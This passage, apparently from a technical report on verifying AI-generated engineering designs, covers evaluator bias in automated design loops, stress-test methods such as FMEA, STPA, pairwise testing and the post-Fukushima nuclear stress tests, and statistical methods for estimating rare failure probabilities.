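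The automated reviewer is a program that scores each candidate out of 100. Yu and colleagues fitted its formulas to 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 megawatts, including TuQiang. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score. The reviewer runs no simulations of its own, and only one of its five measures, fatigue life, directly concerns structural failure.

As evidence that this score predicts a regulator's judgement, Yu and colleagues compared it with scores they produced by marking the same projects against DNV's rules. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With 11 projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The reviewer had also been fitted to these projects, so the comparison does not show how well it handles a new design. Yu and colleagues also report that the scores agreed closely for 89% of projects.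 No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, so it may refer to something else, such as separate measures.

The second part is the approval from the China Classification Society. Yu and colleagues submitted only their highest-scoring design, so there is no rejected design to compare it with. The developers revised the design during the review, so the society certified a different version from the one that was scored. The society's three rounds of questions also covered much more than the score, which measures fatigue but not stability, strength or moorings.

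The pass mark of 85 is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten approved projects would have scored below it. It may be a reasonable target for an economical design, but it is not the minimum a regulator would accept.

The approval is better evidence for the rest of the process, because it shows that the simulations, reports and revisions persuaded outside experts that the concept meets the codes. Yu and colleagues could test the reviewer itself by giving experts several candidates that scored above and below 85, without the scores, and recording their verdicts before anyone revises the designs.

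*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing beams, trusses and frames. A program checks each design against building-code limits and returns any violations to a language model for repair. Compliance rose from 56.8% to 98.6%, with about 5.8% less material. There is a similar overlap between objective and judge here, because the program that guided the repairs also produced the compliance figure.

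Luo and colleagues tested the underlying solver separately against textbook solutions and another commercial program, and required agreement within 1% to 3%. Large solver errors are therefore unlikely for structures this simple. But the agreement does not show whether the program's list of limits, such as maximum stress and deflection, covers every way the structures could fail.

### Defences and what they leave open

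Some faults can be avoided before optimisation begins. The experts who wrote the photonic-device tasks for Momeni and colleagues gave their evaluators deliberately invalid designs to test whether they would be rejected. *NeutronGym* (2026), which uses a simulator to grade AI-designed neutron instruments, required its tasks to withstand trial submissions made without an AI model, and four of its task designs failed. Such trials find only the faults that someone thinks to test for, and Brenner and colleagues discovered theirs after the search had exploited them.

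Another defence is a held-out solver, which plays no part in the search and evaluates only the final design. If its errors are independent of the first solver's, its estimate is free of the selection effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, then when the first solver overrates a design by 10%, the second will overrate it by 5% on average. The protection weakens if engineers run ten finalists through the held-out solver and keep the best, or revise a design until it passes, because they are then optimising against that solver as well.

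Asking an AI agent to check its work more carefully is no substitute for testing on hidden cases. Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to validate every change on the visible cases. Those agents scored no better on the hidden cases than agents given a neutral instruction.

Re-evaluating a design with a more detailed model can bring in physics that the fast one omits, such as crimping and damage in the stent study, but long run times limit how often engineers can do this. One run of the detailed stent model took 17 to 39 hours, compared with about two for the fast one, and Starostina and colleagues report a detailed run for only one of the AI's designs. A weakness that appears only in the detailed model may therefore go unnoticed in the other designs.

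Engineers can also correct the estimates for uncertainty. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, multiplying the winner's apparent lead of 12.5 points by h², or 0.36, gives the correct average of 4.5 points. Less certain estimates need a larger correction, which can put a familiar design ahead of an unusual one with a higher raw score. The size of the error is hard to know, because engineers usually learn it from earlier designs, and an AI-generated shape may be unlike any of them.

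Robust optimisation looks for a design that still works when its shape, material or loads vary. For buckling, Ferrari and Sigmund limited the slope α and required a positive curvature β, which made their optimised trusses and frames less sensitive to imperfections. However, for a simple straight column, one common way of computing strain gave β the wrong sign, and a finer mesh would not have corrected it.

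A robust method also protects only against the variations it includes. *Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (2012) optimised a stiffened cylinder with random dents, but modelled only the two dent patterns that were most dangerous for the initial design. As the optimiser changes the cylinder, a different pattern may become the most dangerous.

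The simplest defence is to optimise less. The loop that Berger and colleagues built for aluminium parts accepted any safety factor from 2 to 5, and the approved designs averaged close to 5. If the simulator overstated strength by a tenth, a part with a computed factor of 5 would still have about 4.5. A loop that minimised weight would stop near 2, and the same error would leave the part below the requirement. The larger factor requires extra metal, which on a floating foundation could cancel the saving that justified using the optimiser.

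## What a stress test has to cover

A larger safety factor protects against errors in the loads and stresses engineers have calculated, but it does little about a condition they left out, such as seawater pouring through an open hatch. Engineers therefore need a list of what can vary or go wrong before they test a design.

### Eight things to vary

The table lists one test of each kind for the floating foundation, along with a failure that the test could reveal. Most of the tests can start in simulation, except the fatigue test, which requires real steel, and the maintenance test, which requires real people.

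| What varies | Test | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Loads and weather | Send storm waves across the wind instead of along it | The platform rolls sideways, where the rotor does little to slow it |
| Material and manufacturing | Recalculate with the thinnest permitted plates and slightly oval columns | A column buckles below its calculated load |
| Component faults | Flood one compartment and remove one mooring line | The remaining lines break one after another |
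| Ageing and fatigue | Load a sample weld in salt water for 25 years' worth of cycles | A crack grows through the wall early |
| Interfaces and control software | Connect the turbine's real controller to a simulated moving platform | The controller makes the platform swing more |
| Operation and maintenance | Have a crew pump out a compartment by following the written procedure | The crew opens the wrong valve and floods another one |
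| Deliberate attack | Feed false tilt readings to the controller | The turbine keeps running when it should stop |
| Conditions beyond the design basis | Raise the waves past the design storm until something fails | Water reaches a hatch and the platform capsizes |

Yu and colleagues covered part of this list. They simulated normal power production and an extreme sea state, and submitted stability calculations for the intact and damaged platform to the China Classification Society. Manufacturing is harder to test at the concept stage. Their system only approximates fabrication limits and produces no weld maps, so nobody yet knows exactly where the welds and their flaws will be.

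The stress test has to cover combinations of rows as well as each row separately. Fatigue damage at a weld grows roughly with the cube of the stress. The foundation's limit on fatigue damage is a third of the damage that counts as failure, which leaves a margin of about 44% above the calculated stress. Suppose a misaligned weld raises the local stress by 20%, and corrosion thins the plate and raises it by another 20%. Either change alone would pass, but together they raise the stress by 44% and use up the whole margin.

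### Where the list comes from

Engineers have several methods for finding out what belongs on the list. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the National Academies count among the basic tools of safety engineering, they take each part in turn, write down how it can fail and trace what would follow. If a mooring chain breaks, for example, the platform drifts and pulls on its power cable. Engineers can test this by removing one chain from the simulation and measuring the pull on the cable. Because FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, it tends to miss combinations.

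A fault tree works downwards from an accident. Engineers put "the platform capsizes" at the top and add the possible causes below, joined by OR where any one would be enough and by AND where all are needed. One branch might be an open hatch AND a failed pump. The tree helps engineers choose combinations to test, but it covers only the accidents that somebody thought to put at the top. Fault tree analysis also overlooks flawed requirements, according to Thomas's *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012). If the specification puts the hatch too close to the waterline, water can get in even when every part works as specified.

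Engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for this kind of accident. The method starts from the idea that components can interact unsafely even when none of them has failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*). *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the analysis into four steps. Engineers first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, such as a platform tilting past its limit. They then draw a diagram of the operators, automatic controllers and physical processes, with the commands and measurements that pass between them. Next, they work out when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons why a controller might issue a command under those conditions, such as a faulty sensor.

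*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the command that turns a turbine's blades so they catch less wind.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example on the floating turbine |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | A storm arrives, the blades stay as they are and the wind overloads the tower |
| The command itself is unsafe | The blades turn while the platform is swinging towards the wind, and the swing grows |
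| The command comes too early or too late | The blades turn only after a gust has tipped the platform |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The blades stop halfway and the rotor spins too fast |

The growing swing is a known problem with floating turbines. In strong wind, the controller turns the blades to keep the rotor's speed and power steady. When the platform swings towards the wind, the rotor meets faster air, and the controller turns the blades to catch less of it. The wind then pushes less hard on the rotor, just when a harder push would slow the swing. As the platform swings back, the opposite happens, and each swing can be larger than the last. The sensors, motors and software all meet their specifications, but those specifications were written for a tower that stands still. An FMEA of the blade motors would not reveal this problem, since no motor fails.

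Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the older methods, most of them 50 to 70 years old, assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. Leveson developed STPA, so this is not a neutral comparison, but the swinging platform supports the argument. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and it can leave out whatever is missing from the diagram. It allows for broken parts, but a weld that cracks slowly receives no commands, so an analyst who concentrates on commands can easily overlook it. An FMEA that goes through the structure weld by weld should include it. Engineers need both methods for a floating foundation because it is mostly passive steel under a computer-controlled turbine.

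### How many combinations to test

These methods produce far more conditions than anyone can test in every combination. Suppose engineers describe the foundation's situation with 13 factors, such as wave direction, mooring damage and plate thickness, and try three values of each. That gives 3¹³, or 1,594,323, combinations. If each simulation takes an hour, running them one after another would take 182 years.

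A smaller plan starts from a standard case and changes one factor at a time, which takes 27 tests. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997) point out in *The AETG System* that this leaves many combinations of two factors' settings untested. The 13 factors form 78 pairs with nine possible settings each, or 702 pair settings in all. The 27 tests include only 390 of them. Cohen and colleagues give a set of 15 tests that includes all 702. This is possible because every test sets all 13 factors at once and so covers 78 pair settings. Such a set is called a covering array, and using it is called pairwise testing.

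The 15 tests can still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once. In the following example, the platform tilts too far only if the waves come across the wind, a mooring line is missing and the turbine is running.

| Waves | Mooring | Turbine | In the 15 tests? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the wind | One line missing | Parked | Yes | Holds |
| Across the wind | All lines intact | Running | Yes | Holds |
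| Along the wind | One line missing | Running | Yes | Holds |
| Across the wind | One line missing | Running | No | Tilts past 10 degrees |

Each pair of conditions in the last row also occurs in one of the tests that passed. Such gaps are unavoidable with 15 tests, because any three factors have 27 possible settings and each test covers only one of them, leaving at least 12 untested. Across all 13 factors, the 15 tests miss at least 3,432 of the 7,722 possible three-factor settings, or 44%.

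Whether this matters depends on how often failures need three conditions, and in software they seldom do. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (Sanchez, 2016) cites a study in which a single factor caused 67% of failures on average, at most two factors caused 93%, and at most three caused 98%. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a similar pattern across many applications, with nearly all failures involving no more than six factors. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors where strong assurance is necessary. But the number of tests rises quickly as the combinations get larger. By NIST's rule of thumb, with three values per factor, covering every combination of three factors takes about three times as many tests as covering every pair.

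These figures may not carry over to a floating structure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) say such testing can be as good as testing everything, provided that the variables have a small set of distinct values and behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Neither condition holds for a platform at sea. If engineers test wave periods of 10, 15 and 20 seconds, a platform that resonates at 17.5 seconds may pass every combination. The order of events also matters, because a line that snaps in mid-storm jerks the platform, while one that was already missing does not.

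Engineers can improve on plain pairwise testing by using the hazard analysis results. The AETG system lets a tester add particular cases by hand and cover a few important factors more thoroughly than the rest. For the foundation, engineers could run all 27 combinations of wave direction, mooring damage and turbine state, and use the same runs to cover pairs of the other factors. NIST has also published measures of how many combinations any set of tests covers, which engineers can apply to the load cases that a design standard already requires.

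### Testing to failure and finding cliff edges

A test at the design load shows whether the platform passes, but not what would happen under a slightly larger load. To find out, engineers raise the load in steps until something fails, recording the response at each step. They can do this in simulation, or with scale models and sample parts, to avoid sinking a full-size platform.

Sometimes the response grows smoothly and gives plenty of warning. In other cases there is a cliff edge, where a slightly larger load causes a much larger loss. Suppose the platform tilts by 7.5 degrees in 12-metre waves, 8 degrees in 13-metre waves and 8.5 degrees in 14-metre waves. An engineer might expect 9 degrees in 15-metre waves, still within the 10-degree limit. But if a ventilation opening goes under water at 8.8 degrees, the column below it fills and the platform capsizes. A design with the opening two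 metres higher would give the same results in waves of up to 14 metres and would also survive the 15-metre waves.

The cliff edge in this example lies somewhere between 14 and 15 metres. Repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the edge narrows that range to about 6 centimetres in four more runs. This works for one load at a time. Finding a cliff edge that depends on several conditions usually takes an automated search.

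What engineers do next depends on the cause. Raising the opening costs little and removes this cliff edge, whereas thicker steel would barely affect it. Cliff edges can also depend on time. A platform that needs electric pumps to stay level may be safe while its batteries last but start to sink soon after they run out.

### The European nuclear stress tests

The largest exercise of this kind followed the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, which involved a tsunami larger than the plant was designed to withstand. European regulators asked the operators of more than 140 reactors how their plants would respond to extreme events, including events beyond the design basis. The exercise consisted mainly of calculations, document reviews and site visits, so "stress test" here means a structured analysis rather than a physical trial.

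FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), from the Belgian nuclear regulator, required operators to assume that defences fail one after another, regardless of how unlikely that is. Operators also had to assume that the plant starts in the least favourable condition its operating rules allow, that outside power is lost for several days, and that heavy equipment cannot reach the site for 72 hours. If an event could plausibly affect several reactors on the site, they had to assume it affects all of them at once. For each stage, they had to report how long they had before fuel damage became unavoidable, where the cliff edges lay (such as water overtopping a dike or batteries running out), and what changes would remove them.

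National regulators then reviewed the operators' answers, and more than 70 experts from 24 European countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The results appear in the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012). Without countermeasures, the core of a large pressurised water reactor would typically start to overheat one to four hours after a total loss of alternating-current power. Some boiling water reactors would take only 30 to 40 minutes. Typical batteries were designed to last one to three hours, although tests at some plants suggested six to nine. Existing countermeasures, such as diesel-driven pumps, could extend the time before overheating to more than 72 hours.

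Such times are more useful than a statement that a plant is safe, because engineers can compare them with the time a repair takes. If connecting a mobile generator takes two hours and the core overheats in one, the generator cannot prevent the overheating. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that at four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions. Ten reactors had no earthquake-measuring instruments on site. National regulators found no technical reason to shut any plant down, but the tests identified hundreds of upgrades, which the Commission estimated would cost €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

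The search for cliff edges was the weakest part. Regulators had asked operators to assume higher and higher floods and report what failed, but operators in only a few countries did so. Many countries argued that a flood beyond the design basis was too unlikely to consider. For earthquakes, nearly half of the countries cited general margins instead of analysing their own plants. The Stress Test Peer Review Board suggests that the short timetable may explain this. Some countries that dismissed larger floods still identified improvements once they considered the question, such as raising the openings into protected rooms.

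The scope also had gaps. Greenpeace (2021), which campaigns against nuclear power, objects that the tests left out ageing and obsolete designs. The criticism is fair, because a corroded pipe may fail in an earthquake that a new one would survive. A separate group examined terrorism and other security threats for the EU as a whole, but not at individual plants. Belgium went further and asked its operators about aircraft crashes and attacks on computer controls.

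European nuclear regulators now expect more than one round of tests. *Guidance on Safety Reference Levels of Issue TU; External Flooding* (2020), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), requires a plant's safety case to assess external hazards both within and beyond the design basis, but it excludes malicious acts.

A similar exercise for the floating foundation could begin by cutting its grid connection. The engineers would then drain the backup batteries, break a mooring line, flood a compartment, and assume that bad weather keeps repair vessels away for three days. At each stage, the developer would report how long the platform stays upright and in place. The European experience suggests that the instructions should require a number for every cliff edge, because a rushed developer may otherwise state that margins exist without saying how large they are.

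### What changes when AI generates the design

All of this also applies to designs made by people. AI generation adds some problems, and the first is unusual proportions. Many code formulas come from tests on a limited range of shapes. Suppose engineers derived a formula for the stress at a welded joint from tubes whose radius was 8 to 32 times the wall thickness. A column with a 6-metre radius and a 60-millimetre wall has a ratio of 100. The formula still gives an answer, but no test supports it. A design loop can easily leave the tested range as it changes dimensions to save steel, usually without any warning from the software. Engineers should check whether the new shape is within the range of every formula used. Where it isn't, they need a detailed simulation of the joint and, if lives depend on it, a physical specimen.

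Some features of a generated design also have no recorded purpose. A human designer can usually explain what a bracket is for. Yu and colleagues' system keeps logs that let reviewers trace a number to the calculation that produced it, but that doesn't tell them why a brace is there. This affects the hazard analysis, because an engineer who doesn't know what a part does cannot work out what happens when it fails. One remedy is to remove each unexplained feature from the simulation and rerun the load cases. If the results get worse, engineers learn what the feature does. If nothing changes, they should check whether a load is missing from the list before deleting the feature, because the feature may be like the side brace on the wall bracket.

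Generated software can include functions that nobody asked for. For example, an AI-written turbine controller might restart the rotor automatically ten minutes after a shutdown. If no requirement mentions restarting, a tester who works only from the requirements will not test for it, and the rotor could start while a technician is inside the hub. To find such functions, testers can measure what share of the program's branches run during the tests. If the share is not close to 100%, NIST advises them to revise the test inputs or cover larger combinations of inputs. A branch that never runs may mean that a test is missing or that nobody asked for the function. In the second case, engineers have to delete the function, or write a requirement for it and test it.

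The last problem is the number of candidates. Yu and colleagues' automated reviewer takes two to five minutes to score a design, so it could score 1,000 in 33 to 83 hours. Testing the same 1,000 in a wave basin would mean building a scale model of each. Physical tests therefore have to serve many designs at once. If all the candidates use the same kind of welded joint, one set of specimens can provide evidence for all of them. If two simulators predict different forces from waves slamming into a wide column, that column should be tested in the basin first.

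Evidence from a physical test applies only to the version tested. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so rerunning the design loop after a failed test may change parts that had nothing to do with the failure. Engineers then have to compare the new version with the old one part by part and repeat every test whose result a change could affect.

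## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A stress test can show that the floating foundation capsizes in 15-metre waves, but not how often it will meet them. Engineers also need to estimate the probability of failure, and the targets are strict: 10⁻⁴ a year for the loss of a floating structure, and about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. The most direct way to check whether a product meets its target is to run it and count the failures.

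### Testing without a failure

If a turbine controller has a probability p of failing any one test, it gets through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that n clean tests leave plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a controller runs for n hours without failing, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n per hour, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. Three thousand failure-free hours support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 hours. A claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine. If the controller fails once during the n-hour test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

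Even with many copies running at once, testing can still take too long to reveal rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

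Engineers usually repair a program after each failure, but reaching the 10⁻⁹ target this way can take too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those 23 bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

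Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time is 16 days, compared with 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. An emergency shutdown function might come close to this case. They considered the 16-day figure optimistic, because systems with infrequent inputs tend to do more computing per input, and someone also has to check whether each answer is right.

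Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They start with an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and only a 1 in 1,001 chance of running another million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a test that lasts a billion hours.

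Littlewood and Strigini also give an example of how slowly fixing bugs improves reliability. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time grew almost 12-fold. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing one of them makes little difference.

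The track record of the AI system that produced a design has similar limits. Tan applies the 3/n bound to outputs that pass an acceptance rule, so after 30 good designs in a row, the rate of bad designs could still be as high as about one in ten. The bound holds only for the configuration that produced those designs, so the count must restart with each new version of the language model.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the IEC's safety standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for the strictest safety level, while another part states that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Civil aviation guidance, by contrast, set no numerical requirement for software errors and called for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice falls far short of showing that a program meets the reliability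 target.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually have evidence besides testing, such as a simple backup system they have verified or the record of similar products, and Bayesian methods let them take it into account. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies these methods to the question of how far a driverless car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver (1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles). The 3/n rule gives 275 million miles.

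Now suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The assessor has no view about the other 10%, so Zhao and colleagues assume the case that is hardest to detect, a car that only just misses the human standard. The odds start at 9 to 1 in the car's favour. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of about

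e^(n(p − ε))

where p is the human rate and ε is the rate the developer aimed for. Solving for n gives 69 million miles. An assessor who is only 10% confident at the start needs a factor of 171 and therefore 476 million miles, which is more than the 3/n rule requires.

The same calculation is less encouraging for the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that a controller fails at most once in 10¹¹ hours, reaching 95% confidence that it meets the target still takes about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years. With these prior beliefs, no amount of testing can support a bound stricter than the developer's own goal of one failure in 10¹¹ hours. Most of the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the testing, which may be scarce for an unfamiliar AI-generated design.

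The result is also sensitive to details of the prior belief that assessors cannot justify. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many successes in a row would give a 99% probability that software that acts only on demand will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor treats every possible failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 successes are enough. The requirement rose to 46,861 when they kept only the chance that the failure probability lies in each of three broad ranges and assumed the worst distribution consistent with those chances.

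According to Salako and Muhammad, small departures from independence between tests can significantly affect the estimate. Running a turbine controller for a thousand hours in the same calm weather is equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

Another approach is to put a product into service gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which use expands in stages as a clean record supports stronger predictions. This suits a fleet of cars better than a single offshore foundation, which can't be deployed in stages.

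Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made many more simulated tests practical since 1993. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether each result is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also correct a common misreading of their earlier paper, which did not propose a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ for all software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

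### The cost of plain simulation

Simulation can reveal more about a structure than about most software. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because an identifiable stress became too high. An offshore platform usually moves closer to its limit as the waves grow, so even a simulation in which it survives shows how close it came to failing. The more efficient methods below use this information.

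Plain Monte Carlo simulation ignores it. Engineers draw N random sets of conditions from the assumed distribution of wind, waves and material strength, simulate each one, and divide the number of failures by N. Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of N runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

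relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 simulated failures (Np = 100). When p is 10⁻⁶, this takes 10⁸ runs. If each run lasts an hour, 10,000 processors would need more than a year to finish them. If each run is a static calculation that takes a millisecond, one processor would finish them all in 28 hours, but the calculation would leave out much of the platform's motion.

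To check a floating structure against the target failure probability of 10⁻⁴ a year, engineers could simulate the worst storm of a random year in each run, but they would need a million runs. A large computer could do this for one finished design, but not for every candidate in a design loop.

### Importance sampling

In a plain simulation, nearly all the runs describe ordinary weather in which nothing happens. Importance sampling draws most of its cases from dangerous conditions and then corrects for having done so. Let f be the real probability density of the conditions and h the density that the engineers choose to sample from. The estimate is

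P̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if case i fails and 0 if it survives. The ratio f/h is the weight of the case. If the engineers sample a certain storm a million times as often as it occurs in nature, each failure in that storm counts for a millionth of a failure.

Take a load that follows a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a structure that fails when the load exceeds 5. The true probability of failure is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. A plain simulation needs about 3.5 × 10⁸ runs for a 10% error. Suppose the engineers instead draw loads from a normal distribution centred on 5, with the same standard deviation. The weight of a load x is then

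f(x)/h(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A load of 5 gets a weight of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a load of 6 gets 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. About half the draws now cause a failure, and their weights average about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is half of that, or 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The error falls to 10% after about 570 runs, around 600,000 times fewer than before.

The method works this well because the engineers knew where the failures were. If the structure also fails when the load drops below −5, as a platform might capsize in either direction, the true probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. But a sampler centred on 5 has only about an 8 × 10⁻²⁴ chance per draw of producing a load below −5. The estimate therefore stays at about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, with a stated error of 10% after 570 runs and 1% after 57,000. The stated error measures only the variation among the draws, so it does not account for failures that the sampler never reached.

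Once engineers know about the second region, they can easily correct the estimate by drawing half the loads around 5 and half around −5, again with about 570 runs in total. For a conventional hull, experience suggests where to look for such regions. An AI-generated hull with unusual proportions may fail under conditions that caused no problems for earlier hulls, so engineers first need to search for failures, which can locate these regions without estimating how likely they are.

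Several methods automatically adjust the sampling distribution as they find failures. They can still concentrate on one failure region and miss another, especially when there are many uncertain inputs.

### Subset simulation and splitting

Subset simulation needs no initial guess about where failures occur. It divides the path to a rare failure into a series of more common steps. If F₁ contains all the conditions that bring the platform fairly close to failure, F₂ those that bring it closer, and so on up to actual failure F, then

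P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last level)

Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each make a probability of 10⁻⁶. Each factor is large enough to estimate with a moderate number of runs. For a platform that must not tilt past 10 degrees, the procedure could go like this:

1. Draw 1,000 random storms from the assumed distribution and simulate the platform in each.
2. Keep the 100 storms with the largest tilts. If the smallest tilt among them is 4 degrees, that becomes the first level.
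3. Make small random changes to the wind, waves and other inputs of these storms. Accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the assumed distribution, and reject any that brings the tilt back below 4 degrees. Continue until there are 1,000 storms again.
4. Keep the worst 100 of the new set, which might all tilt the platform by at least 5.5 degrees, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 storms in a set exceed 10 degrees. Multiply 0.1 for each earlier level by the share of the final set that fails.

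The third step uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods in which each new sample is a modified copy of the previous one. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about 6,000 runs, but the estimate is less accurate than in the earlier examples. Each of the six factors has an error of at least 9.5%, which gives a combined error of at least 23%, and the true error is larger because the modified storms resemble one another. Even so, a plain simulation with 6,000 runs would almost certainly produce no failures.

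Multilevel splitting applies the same idea to events that unfold over time. Engineers simulate many storms and save the state of each simulation when the tilt reaches, say, 5 degrees. From each saved state, they start several copies with different random waves. They split the copies that reach 7 degrees in the same way. The estimated probability of failure is the product of the shares of simulations that get from each level to the next. This method suits a platform whose controller can make a swing grow, because the order of events matters. It requires a simulator that can save its state and restart, and enough randomness in the remaining waves for the copies to diverge.

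Both methods rely on a measure of closeness to failure, which can steer them away from the most likely failures. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives an example with two normally distributed inputs, where the system fails if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure is about 110 times as likely as the second. But as the second input rises from its usual value, the safety margin falls steeply at first and then levels off. Standard subset simulation therefore keeps the cases with a high second input and discards the rest, so in a typical run it never reaches the more likely failure region.

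A run that finds only the smaller region gives an estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, when the true probability is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Over 10,000 repetitions, averaging about 8,400 simulations each, the mean estimate was almost exactly right because occasional large overestimates offset the many underestimates. The standard deviation was 192% of the mean. The formula for plain simulation gives about 193% for 8,400 random cases, so the more elaborate method was essentially no more precise here. It may even be more misleading, because a plain simulation of that size usually finds no failures, and the engineer can then claim only that the probability is below 3/8,400, which is true.

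Kanjilal and Bect's remedy is to divide the range of inputs into sectors and move samples towards failure in each one. With about 9,600 simulations, this reduced the spread to 87%. Plain simulation would need about 41,000 to match that. The gain depends on how the engineer draws the sectors. When one sector contained both the main failure region and half of the smaller one, the spread was about as large as with the standard method.

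*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines the levels of subset simulation with several sampling distributions that move towards different failure regions. It compares this method with an older combination of subset simulation and importance sampling, and with population Monte Carlo, which also adapts several distributions. The table gives the average estimate for three test problems, with the spread between repeated runs in brackets.

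| Test problem | True probability | Older subset method | Population Monte Carlo | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions, 2 inputs | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.35 × 10⁻⁵ (22%) | 5.26 × 10⁻⁵ (45%) | 6.30 × 10⁻⁵ (4.7%) |
| One failure region, 20 inputs | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.72 × 10⁻⁴ (14%) | 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ (46%) | 2.30 × 10⁻⁴ (2.0%) |
| One failure region, 80 inputs | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.56 × 10⁻¹² (50%) | 4.83 × 10⁻⁴ (62%) | 2.13 × 10⁻⁴ (6.5%) |

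With 80 inputs, the older subset method underestimated the failure probability by a factor of about 42 million, and its spread of 50% barely indicated the error. Repeated runs of a method can agree because they all make the same mistake. On the problem with four failure regions, population Monte Carlo converged on only two of them in the run that Helal and Elvira illustrate.

The new method was clearly better on these problems, though the comparison may have favored it. At each step it drew samples from several distributions, while the older subset method drew from one, so the two may not have used the same total number of samples. The test problems were also short formulas with normally distributed inputs, which allowed Helal and Elvira to check the answers with 10 billion plain samples. Nobody can do that for a platform simulation that takes an hour, so an engineer would not know whether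 an estimate was as accurate as the good ones in the table or as far off as the bad ones. Running two different methods is an easy precaution, because if one gives 10⁻⁵ and the other 10⁻⁷, at least one estimate is wrong.

### Surrogate models that choose their next simulation

Even 6,000 hour-long runs are a lot for one candidate design. A fast surrogate model can reduce that number to a few hundred or fewer if it is accurate near the limit state, where errors matter most. An error of one degree is harmless when the platform tilts by 3 degrees, but it can change whether the run counts as a failure when the platform tilts by 9.5.

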